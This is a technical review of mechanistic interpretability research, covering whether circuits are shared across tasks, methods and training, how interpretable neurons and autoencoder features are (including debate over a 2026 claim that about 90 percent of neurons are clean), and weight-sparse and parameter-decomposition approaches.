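Tasks overlap partly because there are so few MLP blocks to choose from. In Gemma 2 2B, 10 percent of the nodes is 24 nodes, and nearly all of those EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two selections of 24 would share at least 22.

This doesn't explain the result for Llama-3.2-3B, where attention heads make up more than half of most circuits but the average gap was still −0.6 points. All six of its task circuits shared 17 nodes: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads put 76 percent of its attention on the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to whatever the task was about, putting 34 percent on the digits in sums and 47 percent on the names in IOI. Such a head could help with many tasks without being specific to any of them.

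To test whether the unshared nodes in a circuit are specific to its task, Li and Subramani removed only the nodes that appeared in one task's circuit and not in another's. In most cases, this harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained the nodes. Addition was the exception, since removing its exclusive nodes reduced accuracy on sums by 95 percent and on the other tasks by only 25 percent.

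### Few neurons recur, but they matter

A reuse of 3.9 percent is low, but chance alone would not explain it. If each prompt's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. Removing the recurring neurons also did far more damage than removing random ones. Gemma 2 2B had about 2,240 recurring neurons on average, less than 1 percent of its MLP neurons.

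In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders were much like neurons in both consistency and specificity. Their reuse averaged 17.3 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for neurons and over 90 percent for heads and blocks. Their specificity gap was 28.3 percent of normal accuracy, compared with 29.7 percent for neurons. But feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, which makes them easier to inspect. Li and Subramani didn't test features in the other four models.

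Results on IOI suggest why so little recurs at this level. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. When they instead removed each prompt's own most important features, the log-probability of the right name fell by at least 12, a more than 160,000-fold drop in probability. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from one prompt to the next.

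Even when reuse is low, the model may therefore be using the same algorithm across prompts, with different neurons for different content. For example, one of Llama's addition neurons responds only to starting hours that are multiples of five. A list of the neurons that most prompts share would miss much of such an algorithm.

### Two methods, two circuits

The circuit found for a task also depends on the method used to find it. EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 for heads and blocks, and 0.16 for neurons. The two methods' scores were only weakly correlated (0.36), and RelP's circuits were in later layers. Even in the Llama models, where the scores agreed most, the overlap for heads and blocks was between 0.15 and 0.45.

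For heads and blocks, EAP-IG did better on the removal test. Its circuits had an average necessity of 0.56, compared with 0.11 for RelP's. Removing one of RelP's circuits therefore did little more harm than removing a random set of the same make-up. For neurons, the two methods scored about the same (0.49 and 0.50), so this test can't show which neuron circuit is right.

A task may have no single correct circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran circuit discovery several times, penalising any overlap with earlier results. It found circuits for the same task that shared very little structure, although each was small, faithful and complete. Its explanation is that superposition spreads a computation widely enough for many different small subgraphs to carry it out. If so, two methods can find different circuits without either being wrong.

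### Several mechanisms under one name

A model may also handle examples of the same task differently. Rai and colleagues first showed that a standard search wouldn't reveal such differences. They mixed sums with an entity-binding task, in which a text describes which object is in which box and the model has to name the contents of one box. They searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping 5 percent of its connections.

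| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The search had combined two mechanisms in the mixed circuit. Of the circuit's connections, 15 percent appeared only in the circuit for sums, 55 percent only in the one for boxes and 28 percent in both. Someone who looked only at the mixed circuit's high faithfulness score could mistake it for one mechanism that does both jobs.

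They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of IOI, entity binding, addition and sequence completion, changing the wording, the subject matter or the complexity, and found a circuit for each. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In just 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in seven neither did.

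Many of the one-way results are compatible with a shared mechanism. In one example, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two failed on sums of three. We would expect this if the longer task includes the shorter one. Rai and colleagues also counted any drop in performance larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be small.

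In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared more connections than those for distant ones. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models combine several ways of retrieving an item, in proportions that depend on its place in the list. By contrast, the circuits for sequence completion transferred in both directions in all nine comparisons, so a change of wording or content doesn't always lead the model to use a new mechanism.

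As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by their attribution scores before searching for circuits. This grouping separated different tasks without using task labels, and it also separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other variant. For the remaining pairs, the circuits it produced were no more clearly distinct than circuits from random groups. The method can therefore detect a stark difference in mechanism, but it can't yet determine how many mechanisms a task involves.

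### Language and arithmetic

The results in the first table suggest that circuits made of heads and blocks are much the same for every task, yet the circuits for sums and boxes didn't work on each other's tasks. These findings are compatible because the tests were different, and two tasks can depend on the same blocks but use different connections between them. Li and Subramani removed nodes, and removing a block that both tasks need will harm both. Rai and colleagues kept only a small set of connections, and a shared block is of little use without the connections that a task requires.

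Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, also compared connections, using EAP-IG on ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" resembled those for calculating "two times one plus three", although the two prompts have few tokens in common. Circuits for calculating an expression were much less similar to those for spelling out the same expression. The circuits therefore depended more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt.

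Arithmetic circuits generally did poorly on grammar and word-meaning tasks, and vice versa. The hardest test of this separation compared two parsing tasks, in which the model had to say which part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, or find the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". The two tasks have a similar structure, but neither circuit could do the other's task. The circuit for parsing an expression also didn't fully work for calculating one. Kisako and colleagues suspect that models, unlike people, don't parse an expression before calculating it.

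The size of a circuit affects how separate it looks. When every circuit had 2.5 percent of the connections, some spelling-out circuits could also do sums reasonably well. They did worse at sums when the researchers kept only as many connections as the spelling task needed, presumably because the larger circuits had included connections that spelling doesn't use.

An earlier comparison of a wider range of tasks had less clear results. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) studied five tasks that test knowledge of the language itself and five that use language for some other purpose. Circuits for the language tasks shared few connections with the others, but they didn't share especially many with one another either. They were nevertheless better at one another's tasks. Kisako and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between overlap and performance,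 and suggest that a few connections may have a large effect on several tasks. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that two mechanisms are independent.

### Shared algorithm or shared infrastructure?

Sharing components between tasks makes it harder to edit one behaviour without affecting others, but it could make models easier to understand. If every task had its own circuit, explaining a model would mean explaining as many circuits as there are tasks, and a small set of reusable parts would be much easier to learn than that.

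The best evidence for such parts comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). They compared IOI in GPT-2 Medium with a task in which a text mentions, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 most important heads for the two tasks together, 25 (78 percent) were important for both. Both tasks use heads that detect a repeated word and mover heads that copy the answer. The main difference is in the heads between these two groups. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, while in the colour task, other heads steer them towards the right object.

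Li and Subramani object that an overlap like this can't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. They are right about the 78 percent alone, although it counts only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks don't contribute to it. Merullo and colleagues also point out that in GPT-2 small, the greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. Some pairs of tasks therefore share far fewer heads than others, which would be odd if the important heads were all ones that every task needs.

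Their intervention is more convincing. GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6 percent of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active but didn't help, because they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads, and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend only to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7 percent. The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit.

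The researchers had to supply the information about which colours were wrong, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model could have worked this out itself. The change in the mover heads is better evidence, because it shows that the same connection does the same job in both tasks. We wouldn't expect general infrastructure to react this way. Feucht and colleagues' swaps between sums and calendar questions in Llama are informative for the same reason, since a result taken from one task produced a specific, predicted answer in the other.

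*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) looked for components shared by tasks that are more obviously alike, namely continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 small, all three tasks relied on the same few heads and on MLP block 9. Removing that block reduced performance by more than 90 percent, and removing any one of three later heads reduced it by between 28 and 73 percent.

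The heads' attention suggests what they do. One head links neighbouring members of a series. When Lan and colleagues mixed months in the right order with numerals in random order, the head linked the months but not the numerals, so it responds to order and not just to the type of word. A later head attends mostly to the latest member, and the MLP block then seems to work out the next one. The case for a shared algorithm is fairly good for the heads but weaker for the MLP block, because a large drop in performance on three similar tasks doesn't rule out that unrelated tasks need the block just as much.

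If models build complex abilities from reusable parts, combining two circuits might produce a new ability. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested this in a small transformer trained only to edit strings of symbols. One circuit repeated a whole string and another reversed it. Neither could perform "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, but a circuit combining the neurons of both did it correctly 78 percent of the time. Another combination reached only 33 percent on a different operation. Mondorf and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation of why combining circuits works. The training data also consisted entirely of related operations, so an ordinary language model may be less modular.

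They also found that the overlap between two circuits can be a poor guide to how well each does the other's task. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end had some of the highest overlaps (0.36 to 0.42, when most pairs had 0.20 to 0.30), but they were worse than most others at doing one another's tasks.

### The same job, done by different heads

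A circuit found in one finished model would be of limited use if further training or a change in model size replaced it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits for four simple tasks over the Pythia models' 300 billion tokens of training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*.

Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for promoting the next item in a series lost that role and another took it over, but the model's performance hardly changed.

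To see whether the algorithm changed, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads in each role again at every checkpoint they tested. They then measured what share of each step of the IOI algorithm depended on those heads. The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that determine the final name. They stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A description such as "inhibition heads redirect the name movers" therefore stayed accurate for longer than a list of the heads involved.

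Some details varied between models. The smallest of these circuits had no duplicate-token heads. In Pythia, heads that lower the score of a repeated name help with IOI, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small work against the right answer. Larger models had larger circuits, with more stable membership. Small models could do all four tasks, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

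Li and Subramani found less stability in OLMo-2-1B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The share of a prompt's circuit that recurred in at least 95 percent of prompts was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 percent, and later stayed below 27 percent on every task for most of training. A large IOI circuit remained important until the last stage, when the developers switched to curated data. Its necessity then dropped from at least 50 percent to between 9 and 13 percent. These measurements track particular heads and blocks rather than their roles, so they don't show whether other heads took over the same algorithm, as in Pythia, or the model began to solve the task in another way.

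## How many neurons and features can people explain?

To understand a circuit, people need good labels for its parts, but a language model has far too many parts for people to label by hand. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 307,200 MLP neurons. Researchers therefore use other language models to describe the neurons and check the descriptions. Estimates of the share of parts that people can understand have risen from under 2 percent in 2023 to about 90 percent in 2026, but over that period researchers also changed the models, the units they counted and what they meant by "understand".

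### Scoring a description

In 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automatic way to score descriptions, which works in three steps:

1. A language model reads passages in which a neuron is active, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. A model that sees only the description and some passages predicts the activation at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
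3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the description was no help.

Suppose a neuron's description is "words for ships", and the test uses the two sentences below. Words that aren't listed have an activation of 0.

| Sentence | Real activations | Predicted activations |
|---|---|---|
| The old ship left the harbour | ship 10, harbour 2 | ship 10 |
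| Steam engines changed the cotton trade | Steam 2, engines 3, trade 1 | all 0 |

The correlation is 0.98 on the first sentence and still 0.93 on both together, although the description missed four of the five words that activate the neuron. A few large values can dominate a correlation, so getting "ship" right is nearly enough to make it high. On the second sentence alone, the description doesn't help predict the neuron's activations. Most ordinary text doesn't mention ships, so a test on random passages would contain many sentences like the second and few like the first.

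A description's score depends heavily on the choice of test passages. Bills and colleagues usually mixed the passages that activated a neuron most with random ones. On this test, 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons had a description that scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half of the variance in their activations. On random passages alone, only 0.2 percent did. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the 1.7 percent figure to the project's most generous measure.

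A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is unreadable, because the first model may have written a bad description or the second may have misapplied a good one. But a lack of human insight doesn't seem to be the main cause of low scores. Software has since described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on a subset that people also described, its descriptions scored slightly better on average than theirs (0.61 against 0.55).

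### Learned features under closer inspection

Features from sparse autoencoders got much higher ratings than neurons. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and obtained more than 4,000 features. A person rated neurons and features on a scale from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

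Features from larger models have often been less clear than their labels suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that seemed to mean "God" but could be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no obvious connection. A label based on the strongest activations would miss this, just as the label "words for ships" missed the steam engines.

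Even an accurate label for a feature may reveal little about what a model has learned. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and automated descriptions of the resulting features can score about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. These descriptions can be accurate because a random network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Monday". The scores may be similar because text already has the structure that autoencoders find, and a random network largely preserves it. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but we can't tell how many from an average score.

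The list of features also depends on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. With about 131,000 features each, the autoencoders shared only about 30 percent of their features. If people could label 90 percent of the features in each of two such lists, or dictionaries, they would have two largely different descriptions of the same model. Some of the differences may be harmless, such as when two autoencoders divide the same curve into different stretches. But the percentage of features people can understand always describes one dictionary directly and the model only indirectly.

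Labels can only explain what the features reconstruct. Even perfect labels for every feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder would leave its 21.7 percent error unexplained. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark (2024) found that a linear map from the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, and the error's size even better, so such errors are not simply noise.

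With the triangle of features A, B and C, the error was exactly half of the input when A and B were both active, so anyone who knew this could have corrected it. In a real model, a predictable error may mean that the autoencoder underestimates some features or lacks others. In either case, people's labels leave out something the model represents.

Neurons don't depend on an autoencoder's random starting values and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues had also shown that circuits made of neurons can be about as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. The main remaining reason to avoid neurons was that people couldn't understand them.

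### From 1.7 to 90 percent

Cammarata, who by then worked at Goodfire, disputed that reason in his essay of 15 October 2026. He estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reported similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

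According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also went back to GPT-2 XL, used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons, and now thinks about 70 percent of them have just one main meaning.

| Year | Unit and model | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Neurons, GPT-2 XL | Predicted activations correlate above 0.7 with real ones | 1.7% |
| 2023 | Neurons, one-layer model | Human rating from 0 to 14 | Median 0 |
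| 2023 | Autoencoder features, same model | Human rating from 0 to 14 | Median 12 |
| 2026 | Neurons, GPT-2 XL (sample of 500) | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Neuron poles, Qwen3-32B | One main job | About 90% |
| 2026 | Neuron poles, Qwen3-32B | Two related jobs | About 7% |
| 2026 | Neuron poles, Qwen3-32B | Not yet understood | 2–4% |

This table does not show a steady rise from 1.7 to 90 percent, a point also made by the blogger thezvi, who thinks well of the essay overall. Two of the figures are for the same model, GPT-2 XL, and a sample of 500 gives a sampling error of only about 4 percentage points. But the 2023 test required a description to predict how active a neuron would be at each token, while the 2026 figure counts neurons with one main meaning. The ship neuron could fail the first test on random text and still pass the second, since harbours and steam engines are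 related to ships.

Counting poles instead of neurons also changes the result. A neuron in Qwen3, like one in Llama, can push the residual stream in its output direction or the opposite one, and Cammarata counts these as separate poles. A neuron with one job on each side therefore counts as two clean poles, although it has two jobs. If 90 percent of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be clean in only 81 percent of neurons. This hardly matters for GPT-2 XL, whose activation function barely goes below zero.

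Cammarata warns against relying on the exact numbers. They depend on the layer, on what counts as one job (closely related idioms in two languages could be one or two), and on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the time. In small samples that he studied more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

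Cammarata's tools can also make a neuron look messier than it is. The audit listed some unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata once removed the overall score from the essay, but put it back because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

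### Branches or a knot?

Cammarata cares less about the percentages than about why one neuron responds to several things. If the reason is superposition, many other combinations would have worked about as well, so we can learn almost nothing from the one the network ends up with.

He thinks most apparent mixtures instead arise through what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts with one job, then picks up related jobs, and then jobs related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but "diy" connects them.

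Cammarata's best-known example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, which he co-authored, presented it as responding to a mixture of unrelated things, but he now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and the corners of pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Almost any two things have something in common, so cats and cars alone would be weak evidence for this explanation, but V shapes also account for which of the other examples the neuron responds to.

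That still doesn't make it a neuron only for V shapes. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a 30 October revision in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. This fits the older evidence better, since images built to activate the neuron contained whiskers and shiny car parts. *Zoom In* also listed cat legs, whose connection to V shapes is less obvious.

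When Cammarata and others first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers learn badly, and weak tools, which made them look even worse. With architectural improvements that later became standard, and the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

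He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories rather than arbitrary mixtures. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has a neuron for each kind. If a shortage of neurons led to arbitrary mixtures, the smallest networks should have had the most of them. This result is good evidence against superposition as the main explanation for that network's neurons, but it comes from an image classifier, which does a much narrower task than a language model.

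*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads the car feature back out of those neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

The argument about neurons doesn't settle whether models use superposition elsewhere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several features without any superposition, so polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model uses it. For example, two features in a pair of neurons could have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so each feature can be read without interference from the other.

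The residual stream could still have superposition even if each neuron had one clear meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 directions in that stream can be perpendicular to each other, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap. If most of those neurons have their own separate meanings, the stream must carry far more meanings than it has dimensions, though only a few of them at any one time.

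### How loose is "one job"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he finds the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

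Loose descriptions are a problem for the 90 percent figure. A description such as "things to do with sea travel and the technology of that era" can cover nearly everything a neuron responds to, but it also covers many texts that don't activate the neuron. Cammarata's view that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer makes this worse, because a failure to find a common theme can always mean that nobody has looked hard enough. Looking harder sometimes helps. In a frontier model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into seemingly random letters. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. But a theme found after the fact is weak evidence until someone tests it on new text.

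Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published some tests of this kind a few weeks later. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, the experts. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the team then checked whether the descriptions could predict what the neurons did.

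Given only a description of a neuron, a model could judge with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternatives were random text. This test is fairly easy because a vague description such as "something to do with the sea" is enough to tell a passage about ships from a random one, though not from a passage about harbours.

In a harder simulation test, the researchers switched off a neuron, which made the language model worse at predicting text, and then replaced the missing activations with ones predicted from the neuron's description. Where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives more weight to activations that have more effect on the model's predictions. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly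 than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore captured well what strongly activates the neurons, but they left out a good part of the neurons' exact behaviour even at strong activations.

Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's activations into modes, according to which earlier neurons drive it and how its output affects later ones. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered much more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic. Sorting activations this way is better than asking whether the activating texts look alike, because a neuron can do the same thing in two texts that look unrelated to a person.

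Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a clear example of this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Someone judging the neuron by its inputs would probably call it polysemantic, although its output has one obvious meaning.

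They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure measures something different from the essay's 2 to 4 percent. It counts individual cases, so a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would not be included. Such a neuron is still easier to use than one that adds both at once, because someone reading a particular answer only needs to know what the neuron added there.

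### Weak activations and unusual inputs

Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations, like the ship neuron's, contribute little to the model's performance. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. Removing these 92.2 percent of activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. If weak activations matter this little, a description can leave them out without missing much of importance, and the low scores on random text in 2023 were partly a result of testing descriptions on them.

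But the figure comes from one model and leaves out an expert that processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) included that shared expert and found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share needed for the same rise in loss to 12 percent, still more than the original 7.8 percent.

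The same analysis covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model has to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

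To account for everything the largest Gemma 3 model does on one token, a person would therefore have to read a lot, even with a good description of every neuron. If 3 percent of those 286,000 neurons were unreadable, more than 8,000 would remain unexplained on each token. Answering a particular question requires far fewer neurons. For example, Arora and colleagues' circuits for subject-verb agreement contain about 200.

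Some of the apparent cleanness of neurons in mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there, which makes it look selective. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. This check hasn't been done on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. No results are out yet from a separate labelling study planned to test the 90 percent figure.

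Even an excellent score covers only the kind of text used in the test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unforeseen situations. Descriptions tested on ordinary text may fail in those situations, and missing a neuron's rare second function would hardly lower a description's score. Nanda has a similar worry about combinations of neurons. In the example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels could be accurate, and someone reading them one at a time would see nothing wrong.

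## Can the parts that are still unreadable be made readable?

A list of labels doesn't explain why an attention head attends where it does, or what thousands of weak activations do together, even if about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, as Cammarata estimates. Researchers have tried to understand the rest by training simpler models, splitting up the weights instead of the activations, and translating activations into words.

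### Models with few connections

In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from the whole residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and gradually lowered the number kept. In the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

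The OpenAI team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, software searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with every other node frozen at its average activation. Each node was as small as one neuron or one coordinate of an attention head's key, and each edge was a single weight.

In one task the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges:

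1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. The last token's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the value from there. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

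That is the whole circuit, and it does the task almost perfectly. Unlike an attribution graph, it also explains the attention pattern, because the key marks where the quotation began.

A more complicated circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket here" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The average shrinks as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 20 tokens average 0.1 and one averages 0.05, but two among 200 tokens average only 0.01. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and stray open brackets in a comment should make it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Tests confirmed both predictions. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

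Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss. But the team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some nodes in the quotation circuit also respond to other things in ordinary code. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of the dense models tested.

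Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Widening a model while holding its number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and easier to interpret, but keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained a problem. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable language models.

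They therefore tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" before every attention and MLP block that convert one model's activations into the other's. The training objective included matching the dense model's predictions in mixed runs, which pass partly through one model and partly through the other. In a test on a four-layer dense model, they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, deciding whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results are good evidence that a readable signal in the sparse model has a counterpart in the dense one, but they don't establish that the dense model computes the signal with the same circuit.

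### Splitting up the weights

A different approach starts with an ordinary dense model and looks for simple pieces in its weights. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders approximate what a model computes with functions of a different form, so it's hard to relate their features to the weights that do the work. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead write each weight matrix as a sum:

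W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ, called a subcomponent, measures how far the input points along v_c and writes that amount along u_c. Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. Suppose v_c is (1, 0) and u_c is (0, 2). Given the input (3, 5), this subcomponent writes (0, 6). Given (0, 5), it writes nothing, so we could delete it on that input without changing the output.

The aim is to find subcomponents such that only a few matter at any one token. An auxiliary network gives each subcomponent an estimated importance g, from 0 to 1, at each token. Training pushes these values down but also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when each subcomponent is scaled to any strength between g and 1.

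The rule covers any combination of deletions because subcomponents can cancel each other out. If two push the output equally hard in opposite directions, deleting both changes nothing, so a method that only tried deleting all the unimportant subcomponents together might discard the pair. Deleting just one would change the output, so both count as important under the stricter rule. Testing every combination is impossible, so training uses random ones and others that an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Another term in the loss favours subcomponents that matter on few tokens, because otherwise one subcomponent can end up doing two unrelated jobs.

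The team applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Leaving out the embeddings, they split the other 24 matrices into 9,972 subcomponents that were in use, about 205 of which mattered at a typical token. Making up to eight times as many subcomponents available barely changed the number VPD used, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features available to them. This is encouraging because a description that keeps changing with the number of available components partly reflects that number rather than the model.

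Many of the subcomponents are easy to label. In one attention layer, a key subcomponent is active on the word "it" and a query subcomponent on verbs such as "is". Together they detect phrases like "it is". To compare VPD with transcoders, the researchers gave a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick out the one that doesn't. Once the researchers ignored very small importance values, subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder features.

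Most attention subcomponents are spread across several heads. The same layer has a head that mostly attends to the previous token, like the early head in the Dursley example, but one pair of subcomponents produces this behaviour in several heads. Deleting the query half of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting other query subcomponents had little effect on it. A circuit diagram of this model with a single previous-token head would therefore be incomplete.

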